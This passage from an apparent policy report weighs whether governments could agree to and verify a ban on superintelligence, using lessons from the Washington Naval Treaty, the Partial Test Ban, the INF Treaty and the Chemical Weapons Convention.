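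In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states could agree to the necessary inspections. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and exist throughout the economy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined AI models closely enough to verify a limit might learn the host's algorithms, training data and military plans. They therefore expect rival states to prefer competition, even when both sides would gain from restraint.

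One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by giving it separate hardware. This might make drones less alarming, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Telling military AI from civilian AI also matters less for a ban based on the amount of training, since an inspector would count the operations used and would not need to know what the model was for. Access would remain a difficulty, because someone would still have to enter the building to count them.

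For now, the size of the equipment makes secret projects easier to detect. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that states cannot easily put them underground. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but warned that this could change. They also estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills for this research, few enough for intelligence services to notice if many of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

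Better algorithms will make a secret project easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years, few enough for an agency to hide in an ordinary office building. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as training, although inspectors would find it much harder to discover a secret research team than a secret data centre.

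Jervis suggested that states reduce the risk of being cheated by dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each can check the other's conduct before giving up more. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual version of their plan, which starts with confidence-building and openness. Washington and Beijing could begin by each declaring a few military data centres and letting inspectors confirm the number of chips. Neither would lose much if the other lied at that stage. The last stage would still be difficult, because each side would have to stop its most valuable work.

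### What leaders believe

The objection therefore depends on what leaders believe about losing control of superintelligence, and on how well they can see what their rivals are doing. A ban is hardest to sustain among leaders who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and think they could control it. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible pose a different problem. An essay in Persuasion replying to Miotti's call for a treaty dismisses both runaway self-improvement and the idea that machines will develop hostile goals. A government that agreed would see little reason for a ban, but also little to fear from a rival's secret project.

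There is little public evidence about what heads of government believe. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many analysts in the American security establishment understand the strategic stakes, and assume that Chinese analysts do too, but they offer no survey or document in support. An analyst who understands that AI could bring dominance also may not worry about losing control of it.

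The heads of AI companies have been more open. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. In the worked example, a state that set p at 10% would build if it thought the chance that its rival was cheating was above 10%. If it set p at 25%, that threshold would rise to 70%. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. His reasoning is the same as A's when A is certain that B is cheating. These men run companies rather than countries, but they show that people can believe a risk is serious and still build.

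Leaders can be badly wrong about their rivals too, as Soviet officials were when they suspected the United States of keeping a hidden biological weapons programme. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. He advises the United States not to exaggerate the military power of general AI, since a frightened rival might attack. But he admits that the government influences these beliefs less than the AI companies do, and the companies have a financial reason to make large claims.

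A government that does fear losing control still has to convince its rivals that it does. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments trust actions more than words. A president who called superintelligence suicidal while his intelligence agencies bought more chips would persuade nobody. He would be more convincing if he opened one of those agencies' data centres to foreign inspectors before any treaty required it.

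## Why navies and nuclear weapons establishments accepted limits in 1922 and 1963

On 12 November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, half of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. Within three months the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy had signed a treaty limiting their navies, although senior officers in the three largest navies opposed important parts of it.

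In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, supported the treaty after resisting a broader one. Armed forces valued both battleships and nuclear tests, so the treaties of 1922 and 1963 give some idea of what persuades a military to accept a limit.

### The bargain of 1922

The treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States and the British Empire could each replace their old ships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties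 also agreed not to start building new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924).

The rules for scrapping left little room for evasion. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the owner of a condemned ship had to remove its guns, ammunition and radio, and either its armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Hughes had proposed scrapping 66 ships totalling nearly 1.9 million tons. The final list was somewhat shorter because Japan refused to give up the *Mutsu*, which it had just finished. In exchange, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

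In return for accepting the smaller fleet, Japan also got a promise that the American and British governments would not build up their Pacific islands into bases from which to challenge it, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The promise covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore.

### Admirals who objected

The US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's and thought the United States should finish the ships it was building. Hughes largely bypassed the board and worked with a few officers he trusted. In Britain, the cabinet overruled Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, who had objected to the ten-year halt because the firms that made heavy guns and armour plate would lose their skilled workers.

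Japan's delegation was divided. Its naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, wanted Japan to be allowed 70% of American naval strength rather than 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who was no relation, led the delegation and overruled him. He was also an admiral, but he believed that Japan could not outbuild the United States. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. The United States and Britain also had financial reasons to accept limits. Congress was reluctant to pay for the American building programme, and Britain was deep in debt from the First World War.

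The Japanese officers who opposed the treaty were overruled but stayed in the navy. Katō Kanji became chief of the Naval General Staff, and resigned in protest in 1930 when the government accepted further limits. In 1933 and 1934 the navy's leadership forced out many of the officers who had supported the treaties. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

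In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to restrain weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) credit the naval agreements with limiting navies for 14 years. That is a fair result for agreements between rivals, and Japan left them lawfully. But a president who overruled his intelligence chiefs to sign a ban on superintelligence would also have to watch whom the agencies promoted afterwards.

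### Why battleships suited a limit

A battleship took years to build, usually in a shipyard that anyone in the port could see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes officials who thought inspections unnecessary for this reason. The British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship before long "from one source or another", and American officials considered capital ships easy to count and hard to hide. A government that discovered a violation would still have had time to start building a ship of its own.

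The parties could count each other's ships more easily than they could measure them. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and British dockyard staff worked out that it was well over its 10,000-ton limit. After the treaty lapsed, Japan built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons behind screens. Foreign navies knew about the ships but badly underestimated their size. The Admiralty had considered small violations unimportant, and it was probably right, because an extra thousand tons would not win a war. Small violations could matter much more for AI if a project slightly over a training limit gained a dangerous ability.

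### Building up to the line

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Few existing cruisers were that large, but all five navies soon began building ships up to the limit, and the rivalry over battleships continued in cruisers. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop it. In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers agreed on a maximum of 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. They also extended the halt on new battleships through 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

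The Washington treaty also left navies room to build aircraft carriers. It put its tightest limits on battleships, which carriers were about to replace, and it let each country build two carriers from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States and Japan did so, and Japan's two conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

A limit on training computation might have a similar effect. If a treaty set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a defence ministry could run many projects just below it and spend the rest of its budget on better data and algorithms. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under such a ceiling for this reason, even if the ceiling is below what developers commonly use. To try to prevent this, the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, much as if a naval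 treaty had restricted the work of naval architects as well as the ships.

### The price of the test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting them.

President Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too. Scientists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered no more than three, and the two sides never agreed. A ban on tests above ground needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect the debris from outside the testing country.

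The Joint Chiefs had opposed a complete ban. In August 1963 they told the Senate that they would support the partial one if the government adopted four safeguards:

1. a vigorous and continuing programme of underground tests
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
3. readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if necessary
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

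General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. Kennedy promised the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's leaders, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The government kept its promise to continue underground tests. The United States had conducted about 350 nuclear tests by the end of 1963, and it conducted about 680 more before stopping in 1992. The Soviet Union conducted about 220 before the treaty and 490 after it. The United States averaged about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, compared with 37 over the previous seven years, which included a pause of almost three years by both countries.

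The treaty restrained the weapons programmes in some ways. Neither country could test very large bombs, such as the 50-megaton device that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. The largest American underground test, in 1971, was just under five megatons. Weapons designers could also no longer test how high-altitude explosions affected radar and missiles. The treaty mainly benefited public health, because fallout from American and Soviet tests nearly stopped. Some underground tests leaked debris across borders, but neither country tested in the atmosphere again.

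So the test ban is a good precedent for weapons laboratories obeying a rule, but it doesn't show that they would accept one that stopped most of their work. The ban let most of that work continue, and the president also promised them funding.

Similar safeguards would be harder to accept in a ban on superintelligence. An agency could reasonably ask for better detection, which would help the ban. Keeping the laboratories and their staff would be riskier, because they could also build the forbidden system. A promise to stay ready to resume the banned work would be the most dangerous. If the Soviet Union had suddenly resumed atmospheric tests, it would have gained some data, and the United States could have started its own tests within months. But if a government kept chips, staff and code ready, a single breakout to superintelligence might be decisive.

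### When inspections reveal too much

Treaties like these are rare, even though both sides would usually be better off if they agreed to spend less on weapons. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. A state can remove that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they want, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it.

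Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period, the first state can secretly spend k on arming, with probability λ of success. Success becomes known at once and brings a gain of G. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. The first state also receives a reward, S, for complying, which it loses if it succeeds in arming or gets caught. Leaving out the discount for future gains, it will comply if:

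[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100, S is 20 and k is 1. If arming has a 5% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs a 16% chance of detecting an attempt, but if the chance of success is 20%, it needs a 94% chance. A battleship is like the 5% case because it is slow to build, so the watching state can miss the violation several times and still discover it before the ship is finished.

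States can agree without inspections when satellites and spies provide this level of detection. Otherwise, inspections have to make up the difference without giving the inspecting side so much military information that it would rather attack or rearm than keep to the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states cannot reach a deal.

The naval treaties fit the model well, and so does the same governments' failure to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription let armies expand quickly, so only inspections could have verified compliance. The Allies had already imposed inspections on Germany, and both Britain and France thought they worked. But the British did not want inspectors at home, because their military stores were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".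 They feared that if France learned this, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. American officials worried about what inspections would reveal to Japan about their defences in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman also study Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein personally, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed inspections of his palaces and this office. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

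During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons they could count from satellites. They accepted inspections for medium-range missiles in 1987, after American negotiators devised checks that revealed less about other weapons.

These cases show convincingly that officials worried about what inspectors would see, but they are weaker evidence that the worry was decisive. Coe and Vaynman argue that fuller inspections would have prevented the Iraq War, but the American government also wanted to remove Saddam and might have invaded anyway. The three arms races in their study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

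The model's result is encouraging for a ban on superintelligence, because it implies that states could always make a deal if inspections were perfect and harmless, however tempting it was to cheat. The victim of cheating would know immediately and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. This might not hold for AI, since a state that had stopped its own research could be in a worse position to respond than if it had never signed. Keeping its chips and staff would make it better able to respond, but other governments would then have to worry about a breakout.

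### Value, horror and a clear line

Scharre and Lamberth cover many more cases than Coe and Vaynman, from medieval crossbows to cluster bombs. They conclude that a limit succeeds if states want it and can make it work. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible relative to its military value. They can make it work when the line is clear, they can check and obey it, and only a few of them need to agree. Whether the limit is legally binding seems to make little difference, because states have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states show restraint in war mainly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind.

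Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, yet states have been much more willing to give up gas. Scharre and Lamberth leave room for limits on useful weapons, since gas has some value too, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks. But the gas ban has a clear line, and so does the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which still allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. By contrast, the rules for submarines allowed attacks on merchant ships only after a warning, and a submarine that surfaced to give one risked being rammed or shot at. Those rules collapsed in both world wars.

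Scharre and Lamberth wrote about military uses of AI in 2022, before most of the current proposals for a ban on superintelligence. They thought a ban on all military AI was probably impractical but limits on particular uses might work. They based this judgement on history, and they chose which cases to count as successes. Still, their conditions for limits to work are a useful test for a ban on superintelligence.

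### How superintelligence compares

The military value of superintelligence counts heavily against a ban, because a system that might defeat every rival would be harder to give up than a type of ship. A ban would be easier to accept if agencies could keep narrower AI for tasks such as guiding drones or translating intercepted messages, just as navies kept cruisers and weapons laboratories kept underground tests. Each permitted system would have to stay well short of superintelligence, but agencies would want the limit set as high as possible.

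The perceived horror of superintelligence is hard to judge. Human extinction is worse than anything a battleship or a bomb test could do, but nobody has seen it begin. By contrast, scientists had found by 1963 that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states did not fully understand poison gas or nuclear weapons until somebody used them. Waiting to understand superintelligence in the same way could be fatal. A smaller accident might persuade governments to accept limits in time, unless the agency responsible kept it secret.

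A ceiling in FLOP gives inspectors a number to check, which favours a ban. But Scharre and Lamberth warn that negotiators rarely predict how a new technology will develop. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing a ban on a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. For superintelligence this would make enforcement harder, because an agency could say its project had some other purpose. A numerical limit is probably better, if the parties can lower it as algorithms improve.

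A ban on development would be easier to obey than the submarine rules were, since a laboratory can stop training without putting anyone in immediate danger. Agencies also have no finished superintelligence to surrender. Scharre and Lamberth think early bans avoid some resistance from officials who depend on an existing weapon, though states may hesitate to give up something whose value they do not yet know.

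Another advantage is that few countries can build the most advanced AI. The naval treaty needed five governments and the test ban three. Scharre and Lamberth note that a few companies and countries also control important stages of chip production, and that the United States used this in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. The test ban survived even though France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive if even one capable country stayed out.

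Checking compliance is the most mixed condition. A large data centre is visible from above, like a shipyard, but it takes less time to build. According to Finke, the fastest frontier data-centre facility so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one is planned to take 12. The building also reveals little about the work inside. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons for this reason. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could change its software as soon as inspectors left. They see more promise in limiting physical things, as the superpowers did when they restricted whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones. For AI, this would mean limiting chips.

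Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier versions missed secret facilities. Baker argues that checks built into AI chips could reduce the problem to one governments have managed before, if engineers can make them secure and private. He also thinks governments should start with a limited system and strengthen it later, since every strong nuclear system replaced a weaker one. But nuclear test bans rely largely on sensors that detect explosions from far away, and a training run produces no signal as distinctive.

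For a state's own agencies, the location of the chips may matter more than their number. Coe and Vaynman observe that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Inspectors at the plants would learn little else of military value, whereas at the bases they might also collect targets for an attack. Similarly, a foreign inspector at a company's data centre in Texas might learn some trade secrets, while one at a National Security Agency data centre could learn whose communications the United States was reading.

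## The missile and chemical weapons treaties that emptied military stockpiles

Governments have let foreign inspectors into secret military sites before. In July 1988 American and Soviet officers began inspecting each other's missile bases under a treaty that abolished a whole class of missile. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, set similar requirements for chemical weapons and now has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Under both treaties armed forces destroyed working weapons while foreign inspectors watched, which makes them the best evidence that a ban can bind a military. Inspectors could not prove, however, that a country had no hidden weapons.

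### The missiles both sides gave up

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. NATO decided in 1979 to station 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe while also offering talks. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, President Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up such missiles entirely. The Soviet Union refused and walked out of the talks two years later. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1987, and on 8 December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

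The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that the ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, but did apply to conventional as well as nuclear warheads. Inspectors therefore never had to find out what a warhead contained.

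By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, a total of 2,692, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. They also destroyed the launchers and closed the bases. Each country could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system before destroying a missile, so neither had to give up any nuclear explosives.

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In return, the United States scrapped the Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes of launch. The Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20, and the United States kept its cruise missiles at sea and on bombers. Some senior officers on both sides still disliked the bargain. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander until June 1987, thought it would weaken the defence of Europe.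 Soviet generals resented Gorbachev's decision to give up the SS-23, a new missile whose range they put at 400 kilometres, below the range the treaty covered. The US Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, which was easier to accept because each country kept thousands of long-range nuclear warheads.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history (Harahan, 2019), recounts that the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the treaty. Few earlier agreements had included them. Under the INF Treaty, American teams of ten could visit 130 Soviet missile sites in the first 60 days, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. Later teams watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made short-notice visits.

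Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's factories to watch its gates day and night. The Americans chose Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20. The plant was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed but that had a stage resembling one of the SS-20's. To tell the two missiles apart, the Americans X-rayed only part of each missile inside its canister, so the rest of the design stayed hidden. In March 1990 the Soviet side sent several missiles out of the gate without letting the Americans X-ray them, and the two governments had to settle the resulting dispute. Soviet inspectors lived in Magna, Utah, outside a private company's plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

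The US Defense Department ran the American inspections through a new On-Site Inspection Agency. Planners expected it to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. Its first director was an army general who spoke Russian, and some of its first inspectors had served in the Pershing and cruise missile units that the treaty abolished. The FBI chose the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Officers who lost their missiles could therefore find work enforcing the ban, and the security services helped decide what visiting inspectors saw. This probably made compliance easier. The Moscow Times (2012) quotes a former American commander at Votkinsk who still admired the Soviet rocket officers he had worked with.

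Despite this access, inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared, currently or in the past. The 2,692 missiles were the ones the two governments had declared. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they had SS-23 missiles, which the Soviet Union had never mentioned in the negotiations. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty, and the American government accused it of bad faith.

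### The missile that ended the treaty

The right to inspect expired on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. American officials say Russia began flight tests of a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. The State Department accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and repeated the charge in every annual compliance report up to 2018.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained how he believed Russia had hidden the violation. The treaty let a party test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range. An AI laboratory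 could use much the same trick by dividing a forbidden training run into several permitted ones.

The United States did not publish the tracking data behind these claims. Its NATO allies endorsed the accusation in December 2018, probably after seeing more evidence than the public did. Russia put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 its Defence Ministry showed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés. American diplomats did not attend, arguing reasonably that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister.

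Russia, in turn, accused the United States of violating the treaty. It argued that American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland used launchers that could fire cruise missiles, that the target missiles in American defence tests were banned missiles under another name, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three claims. The complaint about the launchers had some substance, because on 18 August 2019 the United States fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The treaty had ended by then, as the United States had withdrawn on 2 August after giving six months' notice in February.

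President Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles first. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and on 4 August 2025 its Foreign Ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise. Two months later Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is accurate, the Americans were right about the missile's range, though Ukraine has reason to make such claims while at war with Russia.

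Baker counts the INF system among the strongest in nuclear arms control and credits it with detecting Russia's development of a banned missile. That is fair but incomplete. American intelligence agencies detected the missile without inspectors, years passed between the first tests and the public accusation, and Russia deployed it anyway. The delay was tolerable because a few more cruise missiles did not change who would win a nuclear war, but a delay that long could ruin a ban on superintelligence.

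### A convention with no exemption for armies

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention undertakes in Article I "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer, use or prepare to use chemical weapons. The article contains no exception for defence, retaliation or secret services.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons broadly. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and amounts that suit that purpose. Inspectors use lists of particular chemicals to decide where to look, but the ban also covers unlisted ones, so a new poison is illegal from the day somebody makes it as a weapon. The treaty makes a narrow exception for armies, which lets a country hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals to test gas masks and antidotes, mostly at a single small facility that inspectors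 visit. Drafters of a ban on superintelligence could copy this exception for research on defences against dangerous AI, but they would have to find an equally meaningful limit for AI.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to criminalize the prohibited activities and to apply that law to its citizens abroad. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 binds the Crown, though without criminal penalties, and makes individual Crown servants liable like anyone else. ControlAI's bill only partly settles how it would apply to the government and its officials.

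The Chemical Weapons Convention gave each country 30 days after it took effect there to declare where its chemical weapons were and how much it held. Eight countries eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, including some 40,000 in Russia and 28,000 in the United States. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, watched the destruction. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States finished on 7 July 2023, when the US Army destroyed its last declared rocket in Kentucky.

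Disputes over how to dispose of the weapons safely caused much of the American delay, and the military put up little resistance to disarming. Congress had already ordered the Army in 1985 to destroy most of its stockpile, partly to make way for a newer type of chemical weapon that the country later gave up. Armies had to spend a lot of money and be much more open to comply with the convention, but they gave up relatively little fighting power.

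Albania's experience shows that a government can fail to declare weapons without meaning to cheat. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention believing it had none. In 2002 its army found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in bunkers left over from the communist period. Albania declared the agent in 2003 and had destroyed all of it by 2007. A government could also lose track of an AI project that only a few cleared officials knew about.

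### Managed access

The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Under Article IX, any party may request an inspection of any military or civilian place in another party's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. This is much stricter than the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own bases.

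The negotiators devised managed access to make such visits tolerable. The host must let inspectors in but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, turn off displays and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present, so that a sample reveals nothing else about the work. In a large complex, it can ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random to inspect. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way.

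This works for chemical weapons because inspectors can still find traces of nerve agent beside a covered machine. For AI, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves, and if the host logged them off, inspectors would see only the hardware. The timetable is also a problem, because the host may wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting it inside the perimeter. During that time, inspectors can watch the exits and check many of the vehicles, but they may not search people leaving or their private cars. Four and a half days is little time to clean up a nerve-agent plant, but it is enough to delete training records and carry a model out on a pocket-sized drive.

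No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though governments have often accused one another of violations. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of a site, and the accused would look innocent if inspectors found nothing. The accused could also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The procedure is untested, so nobody knows whether a great power would open a secret military building to the OPCW.

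When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in 1998, it allowed the president to deny an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal would breach it. Governments could likewise agree to a superintelligence ban with no national security exemption, and a national legislature could then add one to the law that puts the ban into effect.

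Challenge inspections have worked for military exercises. Harahan describes the 1986 Stockholm Document, under which any of 35 countries could send four officers to observe another's large exercises. The host could not refuse, and countries used the right five times in 1987. The officers were checking exercises that the host had announced in advance, which is far less sensitive than looking for a hidden laboratory. But the visits became routine, and an AI treaty might begin with inspections that are as unlikely to be taken as accusations.

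### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American airstrikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed an estimated 1,400 people. Although Syria was in the middle of a civil war, inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared, and other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

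But Syria's declaration was false. Syrian forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. The OPCW identified 26 problems in the declaration and had resolved only seven of them by May 2026. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied all the allegations.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects more than 100 others. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets along the coast and in central Syria. *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found* (Karabacak, 2026) reports that Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. The authorities also detained 18 people who had apparently broken the treaty on the Assad government's orders, including senior officers and members of the security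 unit that ran the programme.

The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that Syria had amended its declaration in June to add empty munitions, a production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The American delegate described the bombs as empty, so they do not show that Assad kept a large supply of gas. But inspectors also found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, and most of the old questions about missing agents remain open.

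The search in Syria continues. In early November, a team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Earlier in the year, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could explain them. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that late payments by member states, above all the United States, may force the OPCW to reduce its work in Syria. Even Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said in an interview that he does not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration" (quoted in Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

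If four of 100 suspected sites contain weapons and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have about a 40% chance of finding nothing. If only one site contains weapons, the chance of missing it is 80%. Good intelligence improves these odds, but inspectors have to visit nearly every site before an empty result is good evidence that there are no weapons, and they can't visit a site that nobody suspects.

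For more than a decade, the OPCW knew that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not find the undeclared weapons. It found them after a new, friendly government opened the sites and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Libya, where the authorities that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 disclosed mustard-agent shells that he had never declared. A government deciding whether to trust an AI treaty cannot count on a rival's overthrow to reveal what that rival has hidden.

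### Novichok

The OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, somebody in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

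British scientists identified the poison used in Salisbury in 2018 as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret during the Cold War. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed their analysis. Russia had never declared any Novichok. Britain charged three men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and in December 2025 a public inquiry concluded that Putin must have authorised the attack. In 2020 OPCW laboratories also found a nerve agent of the same family in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

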